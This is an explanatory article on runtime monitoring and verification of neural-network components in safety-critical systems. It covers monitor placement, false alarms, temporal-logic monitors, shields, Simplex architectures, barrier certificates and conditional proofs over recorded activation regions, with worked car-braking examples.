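# Runtime Monitoring of Learned Components and Verification of Their Internal States

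## What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system as it runs and reports whether a stated property holds. The practice is older than machine learning. A watchdog timer that restarts a stalled computer is a simple monitor, and computer scientists have called the wider field "runtime verification" since a workshop in 2001. A monitor needs a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, and a trace, the sequence of states or observations from one run. When the trace violates the specification, the monitor raises an alarm. Many systems also have a fallback, a simpler and trusted action or controller that takes over after the alarm.

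Monitoring gets harder when the system includes a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In a car with a front camera, for example, a network reads each image and reports whether a pedestrian is ahead, and a conventional control program steers and brakes based on that report. A monitor runs beside the network, and its alarm triggers a fallback that brakes the car.

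### The gap that testing and proof leave

The specification is easy to write for some machines. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can express this as a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects.

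The car cannot use the same rule. It should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow down a little for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two. The camera image contains that information, but nobody knows how to write "pedestrian ahead" as a condition on pixel values. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had the same problem with a driving network developed by Audi. They judged it "practically impossible" to express "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on the input. This difficulty is also why engineers use learned components, since a network can learn from examples what they cannot fully specify.

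Testing does not need such a definition, because people can label the test images, but it cannot cover every possible image. The number of possible grey images with one million pixels and 256 brightness levels is more than 2.4 million digits long. Most of them are noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test.

Formal verification covers many inputs at once. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) defines it as finding a mathematical proof that every possible output for a given set of inputs is safe. Someone must first describe that set, which raises the pedestrian problem again. The set of all possible pixel values is easy to describe but too large to be useful. Cheng and colleagues report that proofs starting from it always fail on images unlike anything a road camera would record, such as images without textures. Verification can also take a long time to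 compute, because the algorithms often split a hard problem into smaller ones, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

A monitor avoids both difficulties by checking only the image that has just arrived. But it gives no assurance about the next image, and it can detect a problem only once the car is on the road.

### One image through the network

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The network is a chain of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. In a typical layer, each unit (a neuron) multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights and constants. If the incoming numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is 0.1, the sum is 0.3. The widely used ReLU function leaves positive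 sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron's output is 0.3.

The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. If the layer has 500 neurons, its activations together make one point in a 500-dimensional space, and that point is the latent representation of the image at that layer. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, write this as two functions in sequence:

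z = Φ(x) and y = Ψ(z)

In the car, x is the camera image, z is the latent representation and y is the list of detected objects. Any internal layer can supply z, so the designer chooses where to split the network into Φ and Ψ.

The choice of layer matters because layers carry different information. Early layers stay close to the raw image, while later ones are closer to an interpretation of it and lose some information. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a small classifier to detect traffic in adjacent lanes from the late activations of the Audi network, but it did little better than chance. The network computes the next point for the car to drive towards, and the researchers suggest that it had discarded details unrelated to that output. A monitor that reads only such a layer cannot check a rule about cars in the next lane.

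### Where a monitor can read

The surveys of perception monitors by Ferreira and colleagues and by Schotschneider and colleagues both distinguish three places where a separate monitor can read a network: its inputs, its internal layers and its outputs.

An input monitor examines the image itself. It might measure brightness and noise, or pass the image through an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress and rebuild images. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Simple statistics work well for detecting sensor defects, bad light and bad weather, but less well for subtler changes, such as an unfamiliar kind of object in an otherwise normal scene. An input monitor also has no information about the network that processes the image. Two networks can learn different features from the same training images, so one may fail on an image that the other handles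 well.

An internal monitor reads z. One common design records the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images, then raises an alarm when a new image pushes any neuron outside its range. This takes little computation and reflects how the network processes the image. But choosing the layer is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best layer and method varied by dataset, with no settled guidance on which to use. Designs that read many values or several layers can also need more computation than a vehicle has to spare.

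Output monitors read y. The simplest applies a threshold to the network's confidence score. This takes almost no computation but fails when the network is confidently wrong, as networks often are on unfamiliar inputs. Others check whether successive outputs are consistent. For example, a pedestrian should not appear, vanish and reappear in consecutive video frames. Ferreira and colleagues add a further sensor as a source outside the network. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can reveal that the network has labelled a solid object as open road, but it is much less help in identifying the object.

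Schotschneider and colleagues rate internal monitors highest against all three problems they consider: errors on ordinary inputs, errors on unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. Their ratings summarise what published methods address and do not include error rates. Ferreira and colleagues are more cautious, noting that published experiments conflict and citing a benchmark in which several methods did worse than their original papers suggested.

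*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations that an alarm might indicate and that researchers often conflate: the car is outside the conditions its designers intended, the image differs from the training data, or the network is wrong. A network may detect a pedestrian in fog even if its training data included no fog, and it may miss one on a clear day. An alarm for unfamiliar images is therefore only indirect evidence of an error.

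### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a failure to warn about a real problem. In the car, a false alarm causes needless braking, and a miss may lead to a collision.

Dario and colleagues counted both for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images and treated an image as an error if the network failed to mark the runway accurately or marked something else. The network was wrong on about 20% of them. The table gives the results for their internal monitor, which compares activations near the output with ranges from training. The counts in the table are calculated from the published proportions.

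| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 88 (errors caught) | 146 (false alarms) |
| No alarm | 358 (misses) | 1,620 |

The monitor caught about one error in five, and six in ten of its alarms were false. It still did better than chance, since the same number of alarms raised at random would have caught about half as many errors. But the error rate fell only slightly, from 20% with no monitor to 18% on the images it let through.

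The researchers then added two more monitors, one for flight conditions and one for unusual image properties such as brightness. The three together caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, and random rejection at that rate would have caught about 41% of the errors. Some of the rejections were deliberate, because the flight-conditions monitor excludes any image from outside the specified approach path even if the network reads it correctly. Dario and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

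Most monitors have a threshold that trades false alarms against misses. For example, widening the permitted ranges reduces false alarms but adds misses. Calibration, which sets the threshold from held-out data, can control the rate of one of these mistakes, but it cannot add information that the monitor's signal lacks.

These counts also weight all errors equally. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does, while missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic. A monitor could catch most of a network's errors and still miss the dangerous ones.

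### Checking a run and proving something about a region

A runtime monitor checks one run of a system as it happens, and its verdicts apply only to that run. It receives an image, an activation or an output and gives a verdict on it. It can also check rules that extend over time, such as "after a pedestrian appears, braking begins within half a second". Engineers write these rules in a formal language called temporal logic.

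Unlike runtime monitoring, a proof over internal values is done before operation and covers every point in a region, including points that no image has ever produced. Suppose the car brakes whenever the score 2a − b + 0.5 is positive, where a and b are activations, a is between 0.2 and 1, and b is between −0.1 and 0.6. The score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3. Since the lowest score is positive, the car brakes for every point in the region. Proofs about real networks have the same aim, but the worst case is much harder to find because these networks have many more activations and several nonlinear layers.

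This arithmetic does not show whether the next image will land in the region. A runtime monitor can check this by testing whether a and b are within their ranges. Cheng and colleagues combined verification and monitoring in this way in 2019. The result is a conditional proof, which holds only while the assumption that the monitor checks is true. Neither the arithmetic nor the range check shows whether the region corresponds to pedestrians at all.

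### The senses of "latent verification"

The term "latent verification" is not settled, and similar wording can refer to quite different guarantees. The meaning closest to monitoring is proving that a property holds for every point in a region of a network's representation space. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that screen harmful prompts to language models. It defines the region from the activations of known harmful prompts, because "harmful" is hard to define in terms of text, just as "pedestrian" is hard to define in terms of pixels.

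Some researchers prove properties over the latent space of a second network that generates images. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, attach such a generator to the front of a driving controller and verify the two together, so that a region of a few generator settings represents a large family of road images. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, use sets in a latent space to describe changes of pose, viewpoint and occlusion, which have no simple formula in pixels. The usefulness of these proofs depends on how well the generated images match real ones. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) includes a guarantee that a controller keeps an aircraft on the runway from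 a large region of starting states, but only for the images its generator approximates.

In robotics, a "latent safety filter" works inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that computes which latent states lead to failure. It relies on the world model's learned predictions and on a trained classifier that determines what counts as failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) warns that a certificate about the latent state does not automatically certify the real system.

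Work on language models often uses "verification" without meaning proof. In *HSRM* (2026), the verifier is a small trained network that ranks candidate answers using the language model's activations. The "latent verifier model" in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) outputs a probability, and "latent" refers to a hidden true-or-false variable.

Finally, "latent space" can refer to a mathematical device for representing sets, with no learned representation involved. Koller and colleagues represent a set of inputs as a projection of a higher-dimensional cube. The cube stays fixed while the projection changes from layer to layer, so they can trace an unsafe output back to the inputs that might cause it. Their proofs concern the network's ordinary inputs and outputs.

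### Three questions to ask of any monitor

The first is which property the monitor checks. A range monitor in the car checks that activations resemble those from training, which can be very different from checking that the network is right, as the 358 misses in the runway experiment show.

It also matters what assumption a monitor's verdict depends on. A lidar cross-check assumes the lidar still works in the rain that has blurred the camera. A proof over a region assumes the activations stay inside that region, and a confidence threshold assumes the model's confidence is low when it is wrong.

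Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for learned components don't address what should happen after the warning. Engineers usually have the system switch to a simpler controller, but it is hard to build one for a car that needs a learned component to detect pedestrians. Handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the driver must react quickly. Emergency braking may be unsafe too, for instance on a highway, where a false alarm would stop the car in front of moving traffic.

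## Proofs about behaviour during operation

A fallback prevents harm only if the alarm that triggers it is right and comes early enough. Engineers can prove both for some systems, once they have written the rule precisely and can measure the quantities in it. Most of these proofs treat the learned component as a black box. They cover what the system does, such as how close a car comes to a pedestrian, but not the activations that led to it.

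### From a written rule to a monitor

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. In linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, a run is a sequence of steps, and most rules use these operators:

- "Always p" holds if p is true now and at every later step.
- "Eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step.
- "p until q" holds if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

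The operators can be nested, as in "always, if a pedestrian is ahead, then eventually the car brakes".

Such a rule describes whole runs, including endless ones, but a monitor has only the beginning of a run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts. The verdict is "false" if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, "true" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Take the rule "the car does not move until its self-test has finished". While the car stands still and the test is running, the verdict is inconclusive. It becomes permanently false if the car moves before the test finishes, and permanently true if the test finishes first.

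A program can build the monitor. It translates the rule and its negation into two automata, which are machines with a finite number of states that read a trace one step at a time. For each state, the program checks whether the automaton would accept at least one endless continuation from there, and discards the state if not. During operation, both automata read the same trace. When the automaton for the rule has no state left to move to, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule, and the verdict is false. When the automaton for the negation has none left, the verdict is true. The program can also merge the two automata into one machine with as few states as possible. The self-test rule needs only three states, one for each verdict.

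Bauer and colleagues prove that this machine gives its verdict at the earliest step at which the trace determines it. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, but they did not see this growth in the monitors they built for 97 rules from a published collection of software specifications. For the 54 rules on which a monitor could reach a verdict, the number of states was close to the length of the rule.

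Another construction, from Pnueli and Zaks's *On the Merits of Temporal Testers* (2008), builds a small machine for each part of a rule. At every step, the machine outputs whether its part holds from there on. The machine for a larger part takes this output as input, as if it were an ordinary measurement. The machine for "until" relies on the fact that "p until q" holds now exactly when either q is true now, or p is true now and "p until q" holds at the next step. Since the answer can depend on the future, the machine guesses it and checks the guess against later steps.

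### Robustness values

A yes-or-no verdict treats a clearance of 1.01 m the same as one of 10 m. Signal temporal logic applies the temporal operators to measured quantities and attaches time limits to them, and it can also give each trace a robustness value. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed such values for temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), restated them as simple rules. Each rule computes the value of a formula from the values of its parts:

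| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| A measured margin is at least 0 | The margin itself |
| Not p | The value of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | The smaller of the two values |
| p or q | The larger of the two values |
| Always p, within a time interval | The smallest value of p in the interval |
| Eventually p, within a time interval | The largest value of p in the interval |
| p until q, within a time interval | For each moment in the interval, the smaller of q's value then and p's lowest value before then; the largest of these results |

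Suppose a car must always stay at least 1 m from a pedestrian, and four successive measurements give clearances of 2.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9 m. Subtracting the required 1 m gives margins of 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 m. For an "always" rule, the robustness value of the trace is the smallest margin, which here is −0.1 m. The negative sign means the car broke the rule, and the size means it did so by 10 cm.

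During the run, the monitor does not have the later measurements. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, handle this by computing an interval that contains every value the finished trace could still have. If the example run continues beyond the fourth step and clearance cannot fall below zero, the intervals are:

| Step | Clearance | Margin | Possible final values | Verdict |
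|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 m | 1.4 | −1 to 1.4 | Inconclusive |
| 2 | 1.6 m | 0.6 | −1 to 0.6 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 1.2 m | 0.2 | −1 to 0.2 | Inconclusive |
| 4 | 0.9 m | −0.1 | −1 to −0.1 | Violated |

The violation appears only at the fourth step, when the upper end of the interval drops below zero. The shrinking margin is a useful warning before that, but not a prediction, because the pedestrian might have stepped back after the third measurement.

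Suppose an "until" formula requires the car to stay below 5 m/s until the pedestrian is at least 3 m away. Over three steps, the car drives at 4, 4.5 and 4.2 m/s, and the distance is 1.5, 2 and 3.5 m. The distance condition first holds at the third step, with a margin of 0.5 m. The lowest speed margin before that is 0.5 m/s, so the robustness value is 0.5. The calculation compares metres with metres per second, so the size of the result depends on the engineer's choice of units, but its sign does not.

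Computing these intervals takes little computation. Deshmukh and colleagues' monitor updates them as each measurement arrives and keeps only the recent highs and lows that can still affect the result. They used it to stop simulations, mostly of models from the car industry, as soon as the verdict was certain. In most experiments this saved 10–20% of the simulation time, and the monitor added less than 1%.

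The robustness value also shows how much measurement error a verdict can tolerate. Donzé and Maler show that the verdict stays the same if every margin changes by less than the size of the robustness value. In the example, a sensor that reads 15 cm too short could have caused the apparent violation at the fourth step. A value of exactly zero tolerates no error. Deshmukh and colleagues count it as satisfying the rule, whereas *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive.

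These values measure distance from a limit but not closeness to a deadline. Under the rule "the car slows to below 1 m/s within five seconds", a car that stops after two seconds and one that stops after 4.9 seconds both get a value of 1, because "eventually" takes the largest margin no matter when it occurs. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later without changing the verdict.

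### What a finite run can settle

If the run has no fixed end, measurements can refute the clearance rule but never confirm it. One measurement of 0.9 m permanently refutes "never closer than 1 m", but even after a million safe measurements the next one could be 0.9 m. "Eventually the car reaches its destination" can be confirmed by arrival but never refuted, because however long the car has driven, it could still arrive later.

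No finite trace can prove or disprove an "always eventually" property, such as "the camera always eventually delivers another image". A frozen camera could still deliver another image no matter how long it has been frozen, and one that has delivered images regularly could still freeze permanently. A monitor for this rule would therefore run indefinitely without reporting a verdict.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "bad" if it already refutes a rule, "good" if it already confirms it, and "ugly" if no finite continuation can do either. Following Pnueli and Zaks (2006), they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly traces. By this test, 43 of the 97 rules in their collection were not monitorable, and the monitor for each had a single state and always output "inconclusive".

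Engineers can often fix such a rule by adding a deadline. A monitor can refute "A new image always arrives within 0.2 seconds" as soon as 0.2 seconds pass without a new image. Limiting the clearance rule to a single trip also helps, because a monitor can then confirm at the end of the trip that the car kept its distance throughout.

Monitorability is a weak requirement, since it means only that a verdict always remains possible. Bauer and colleagues construct a rule that shows this. Applied to the car, it might be "either the car stays stopped or creeps forward until the road is clear, or it stays stopped for ever". The rule is monitorable, because a clear road would confirm it and driving off at speed on a blocked road would refute it. But if the road never clears, a car that stays stopped satisfies the rule and a car that creeps forward for ever violates it. The monitor outputs "inconclusive"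 for both, so even a long run with no reported violation is not always evidence that the car is following the rule.

Some rules concern what a system could do rather than what it did, and checking them can take more than one run. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2025) gives the example of a server that must not be able both to accept a query and to close the connection from the same state. Each run shows only one of these actions from that state, so a monitor needs at least two runs from the same starting state to detect a violation. If the choice comes later in the run, the monitor must also have reason to believe that both runs reached the same state, which is harder when the system behaves randomly.

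### Enforcement, shields and Simplex

An alarm at the fourth step comes after the car has broken the rule. Runtime enforcement aims to prevent such violations by changing the system's actions. Enforcement has its own limits, so Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) characterise the rules a program can enforce separately from those it can monitor.

Traditional enforcers for software intervene when the next event would violate the rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, warn that this may be too late for a learning system in the physical world. For example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle on a road divided into cells. At each step it lowers its speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and then moves that many cells. The car starts four cells away at speed 3. If it keeps its speed, it will end the step one cell from the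 obstacle without hitting it, so a traditional enforcer allows the move. But at the next step, even if the car brakes, it moves two cells and crashes. If it had braked at once, it would have moved two cells and then one, and stopped a cell short of the obstacle.

A shield is an enforcer that blocks any action after which the system could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. Könighofer and colleagues describe how a program computes a shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The program treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment, which the system loses if the rule is violated. It can start with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly add every state from which no action is certain to keep the system out of the set, whatever the environment does. When no more states can be added, the remaining states are safe, and the shield permits exactly those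 actions that keep the system among them. In the example, four cells at speed 3 is a safe state, but the shield permits only braking there.

A shield can be placed before the learned controller, to remove unsafe actions from its options, or after it, to check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Both work during and after training. Shielding during training matters for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and would otherwise try many unsafe actions.

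To provide this guarantee, the program must analyse every reachable state in advance and store the results, which is impractical for large environments. One approach that Könighofer and colleagues describe analyses only the next few steps while the system runs, but it has no upper limit on how long the analysis takes. It therefore suits systems that can safely wait for an answer, which excludes a fast-moving car. When the environment is partly random, a shield may have to block actions whose probability of staying safe is too low, in which case it does not guarantee safety. Researchers applied such shields to 31 Atari games with 43 safety rules, looking only a limited number of steps ahead. The resulting players were the safest available at the time, but this does not prove that they would never break the rules.

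*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the Simplex architecture as an active controller that makes most decisions and a backup controller that can override it. The active controller can be an unverified neural network. Engineers keep the backup simple enough to verify, and accept that it may perform worse. Simplex hands control to the backup, whereas a shield may correct a single action and then let the network continue.

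The safety argument for Simplex depends mainly on the backup and the switching rule. If the backup can keep the system safe from every state in some region, and the switch always happens before the system leaves that region, then the system stays safe whatever the active controller does. A good region is hard to find. A small one causes frequent switching and makes less use of the network, while one that is too large includes states from which the backup cannot recover. In the car, the backup may also depend on the same faulty perception as the controller it replaces.

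### The timing condition

Every form of prevention must satisfy the same condition:

detection time + switching time + recovery time ≤ time left before harm

Detection time runs from when the danger arises to when the monitor raises the alarm, so it includes sensor delay, the monitor's computation, and any waiting that engineers add to reduce false alarms. For example, a monitor that receives ten images a second and waits for three suspicious ones in a row needs at least 0.2 seconds after the first to raise the alarm. Recovery time is how long the fallback takes to make the system safe.

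For a braking car, it is easier to add up distances, because braking itself delays the collision. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 6 m/s², this is 225/12 = 18.75 m, and the stop takes 2.5 seconds. If detection and switching take half a second, the car travels 7.5 m at full speed before it starts braking, so it needs 26.25 m in total.

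The delay can cause a collision even when the monitor's verdict is correct. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 m away when the danger arises. With no delay, the car stops 1.25 m short. With half a second of delay, it has only 12.5 m left when it starts to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

The original clearance rule is therefore useless as a trigger for braking at this speed. In the earlier example, the last inconclusive measurement left a margin of 0.2 m, which a car at 15 m/s covers in about 13 milliseconds. Engineers can solve this by monitoring a stricter margin that includes the stopping distance:

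margin = clearance − 1 − 0.5v − v²/12

At 15 m/s this margin reaches zero at a clearance of 27.25 m, which leaves enough room to stop 1 m from the pedestrian. The earlier alarm causes needless stops, since many pedestrians within 27 m of a moving car never step into its path. A shorter delay or stronger brakes would reduce the number of these stops without making the car less safe.

### Certificates

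The formula for stopping distance works because a braking car is simple. More complex systems need a more general way to prove that they will stay safe, and one option is a certificate. This is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system and satisfies conditions that together imply the desired property. To prove safety, researchers commonly use a barrier function B with three conditions:

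1. B is at least zero in every state where the system may start.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is at least zero, its rate of change plus α(B) is at least zero, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Under condition 3, B can decrease while it is large but not when it reaches zero. If B starts at or above zero, it therefore never becomes negative. B is negative in all unsafe states, so the system never enters them.

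For the car, let d be the distance to a stationary pedestrian and let B = d − v²/12, the distance that would remain after full braking. Under full braking both terms fall at the same rate, so B stays constant. A car travelling at 15 m/s and 20 m away has B = 1.25 m, so if it brakes fully it stops 1.25 m from the pedestrian. If it holds its speed instead, B falls by 15 m every second and reaches zero in less than a tenth of a second. After that, even full braking cannot prevent a collision.

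For harder control problems, researchers train a neural network to serve as B, often together with the controller. Training does not ensure that the conditions hold everywhere, so the network still has to be verified. The usual method covers the entire state space, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a grid. If the required precision calls for 100 points along each dimension, a six-dimensional system needs 100⁶, or a trillion, points. A single run traces a line through the same space, so about 100 points would be enough to cover it.

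### Verifying a neural certificate on the fly

Nobody knows in advance which path a system will take, but over a few seconds it can reach only a small part of the state space. Henzinger and colleagues use this to verify the certificate during operation. At regular intervals, their monitor observes the current state and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short lookahead time. It then checks the certificate's conditions throughout that region. If they fail anywhere, the monitor raises an alarm and can trigger a fallback.

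The lookahead has to be longer than the time the fallback needs. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, the lookahead is 2ε + h. One ε covers the time spent on the check, and the other the wait until the next check finishes. Henzinger and colleagues prove that with this lookahead a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate holds for at least the next h seconds, as long as each check takes less than ε. For the car, switching and braking take three seconds together, so a monitor that observes it every 0.1 seconds needs a lookahead of 3.2 seconds.

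Their working version is for certificates built from ReLU neurons. It does not need to read the controller, only to have limits on the commands the controller can give, such as the greatest possible acceleration. Each check works as follows:

1. Starting from the current state, the monitor adds all states that the system could reach in one time step, then in two, and so on. Together they form a widening cone.
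2. If the cone reaches the end of the lookahead without touching an unsafe state, the system is safe for now and the check ends.
3. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor searches between that state and the current one for a point on the certificate's boundary, where B is zero.
4. It notes which neurons of the certificate network are active at that point. All states with the same pattern of active neurons form a region where the network is linear, so the monitor can check the certificate there with a simple set of linear inequalities.
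5. It moves on to neighbouring regions, whose patterns differ by one neuron, and widens the cone again until it reaches the end of the lookahead. Any region that fails the check triggers the fallback.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite that approaches another in orbit while staying within its line of sight. The state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. For comparison, they ran SEEV, a tool that verifies the entire state space in advance, on four certificate networks. SEEV proved the two smallest correct, in 50 and 253 seconds. It took six seconds to find that the largest, with 16 layers of 16 neurons, was faulty. On the remaining network, with eight layers of 16 neurons, it ran for more than two hours without producing a result.

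The monitor then followed 323 runs from random starting states. It raised no alarms for the two correct certificates and found violations in both of the others, including the one that SEEV could not settle. The results for the largest network depended strongly on the lookahead:

| Lookahead | Runs with an alarm, out of 323 | Average time per check in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 6.5 ms |
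| 8 s | 31 | 5.7 ms |
| 12 s | 68 | 6.5 ms |
| 16 s | 124 | 10.4 ms |
| 20 s | 181 | 8.9 ms |

Across all the networks and lookaheads, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100 available. However, the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, which an average does not establish. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer when the system is near the certificate's boundary, because the monitor has more regions to examine. This is also where a late result matters most. They suggest running several checks in parallel if one takes too long, with a longer lookahead to make up for the delay.

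Each alarm points to a real fault in the certificate, but the fault may lie in a part of the cone that the satellite would never have entered. The rise from 5 alarms to 181 therefore does not mean that the satellite was in danger in 181 runs, and an operator might reasonably regard some of the alarms as false. The cone includes everything the controller could do within its limits, so it contains more irrelevant states as the lookahead grows. The reported results cover how many faults the monitor found and how fast, but not how many dangerous approaches a fallback would have prevented.

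### What the proofs assume

A monitor that only reads a trace does not need a model of the system, which is one reason runtime verification suits learned components. Preventing a violation requires a model, because it depends on what could happen next. The shield uses a model of the environment, and the certificate monitor uses linearised equations for the satellite's motion. If the model is wrong, the proof still holds for the model but may not hold for the real system. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28.1 m to stop, or 35.6 m with the half-second delay. A monitor that assumes 6 m/s² would raise the alarm more than 8 m too late.

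A second monitor can check some of these assumptions. Könighofer and colleagues describe an approach by Fulton and Platzer in which a learning system may take only actions proven safe, as long as the environment matches the model used in the proof. When the monitor detects a mismatch, the proof no longer applies, and the method is designed to guide the system back to states that the model covers. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not rule it out.

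Errors in measurement can be just as serious. Suppose the car is 30 m from the pedestrian and the monitor measures the car's speed as 15 m/s. The stricter margin is then 2.75 m. If the true speed is 16 m/s, the margin is −0.33 m and the alarm should already have sounded. The tolerance in Donzé and Maler's theorem applies to the computed margin, and here an error of 1 m/s in speed changes that margin by more than 3 m. The monitor also has no measurements between samples, and a car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between samples taken every 0.1 seconds. Temporal-logic monitors exist for uncertain inputs, but they need a bound on the uncertainty.

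For the car, the most important measurement comes from the learned component. If the network misses the pedestrian, the monitor receives either no clearance to check or the distance to something further away. Its calculation is still correct, but the margin it computes is too large because the input is wrong. None of the methods in this section can detect that error unless another sensor's readings conflict with the network's output.

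The rule may also be wrong. A pedestrian can walk up to a parked car and touch it, which violates "never closer than 1 m" even though the car has done nothing. No shield exists for this rule because the pedestrian can always force a violation. Engineers would have to limit the rule to moving cars, or to pedestrians who are not approaching, and each limit would leave some situations outside the proof.

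## Proofs that hold while internal values stay in a recorded region

A proof about stopping distance is of little use if the network is wrong about the road. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for proofs about the network itself, such as a proof that it never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right. Their method, first published in 2019 and presented at a conference in 2020, proves such rules only for the last few layers. A runtime monitor then checks an assumption that connects the proof to the images the car receives.

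### From labelled images to a proof

The method splits the network as before into z = Φ(x) and y = Ψ(z), where x is the image, z the activations of one layer and y the output. For the Audi network, y is the next point to drive towards and the direction the car should face. The method has five steps:

1. Cut the network near its output. Φ then contains almost all the layers, and Ψ only the last few.
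2. Train a condition classifier. People label the training images according to whether the road bends right, and a small network h learns to give the same answer from z. It outputs 1 for a right bend and 0 otherwise, and it must be correct on every training image.
3. Record a region. Engineers run the training images through Φ and note the smallest and largest value of each neuron. The recorded region R contains every point within these limits.
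4. Search the region. Engineers describe the dangerous outputs with linear inequalities, such as "the next point lies more than a certain distance to the left". A verifier then determines whether R contains any z for which h(z) = 1 and Ψ(z) is dangerous. If it contains none, the proof is complete.
5. Monitor the region. During operation, the monitor compares each new z with the recorded limits and raises an alarm if z is outside R.

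Nobody has to define a right bend in pixels, because h replaces that definition. The verifier can ignore the image and all the layers in Φ.

Engineers can also widen each range by a small margin, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes. A wider margin causes fewer alarms but adds points that the proof must cover.

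### Why the proof is conditional

Cheng and colleagues support the method with two lemmas. Both assume "perfect generalization", meaning that h gives the right answer for every possible image.

- Lemma 1: if no point z in the whole activation space has both h(z) = 1 and a dangerous Ψ(z), then no image of a right bend produces a dangerous output.
- Lemma 2: the same conclusion holds if the verifier searches only a set S, as long as S contains Φ(x) for every possible image x.

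Lemma 1 holds because every image produces a point in the activation space, and the verifier has ruled out all the dangerous points. The proof of Lemma 2 is the same, with S in place of the whole space.

A program can compute a suitable S by starting from all possible pixel values and working out how far each layer's activations could vary. But proofs that start this way fail on images that no road camera would record.

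The recorded region R is smaller because it comes from real images, but a future image may produce a point outside it, so R does not satisfy the condition in Lemma 2. The guarantee therefore applies to individual images. If Φ(x) is in R and the road bends right, the output is not dangerous. If the output were dangerous, then by perfect generalization h(z) would be 1 for z = Φ(x), and z would be a point in R that the verifier has already ruled out.

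The monitor can check whether Φ(x) is in R, but not whether h is right. The guarantee therefore still depends on h being right, which nothing tests during operation.

It also covers only the current image. A recorded region has no lookahead like the one Henzinger and colleagues use, so one image may fall well inside it and the next outside. The fallback then has only the time that remains after the second image.

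### An example with two neurons

Suppose the layer has two neurons, n1 and n2, whose values stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 on the training images. The output is dangerous if n1 − n2 is at least 0.6. For simplicity, let h output 1 everywhere.

The proof fails because it has to cover every point in the square that the ranges describe, including n1 = 0.6 with n2 = −0.1, where the difference is 0.7. The dangerous points fill only about 1% of that square, and the training images may never have produced values near them.

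Now suppose the engineers also recorded n2 − n1 and found that it stayed between −0.3 and 0.4. Then n1 − n2 stayed between −0.4 and 0.3. Its largest value in the new region is 0.3, which is below 0.6, so the proof succeeds.

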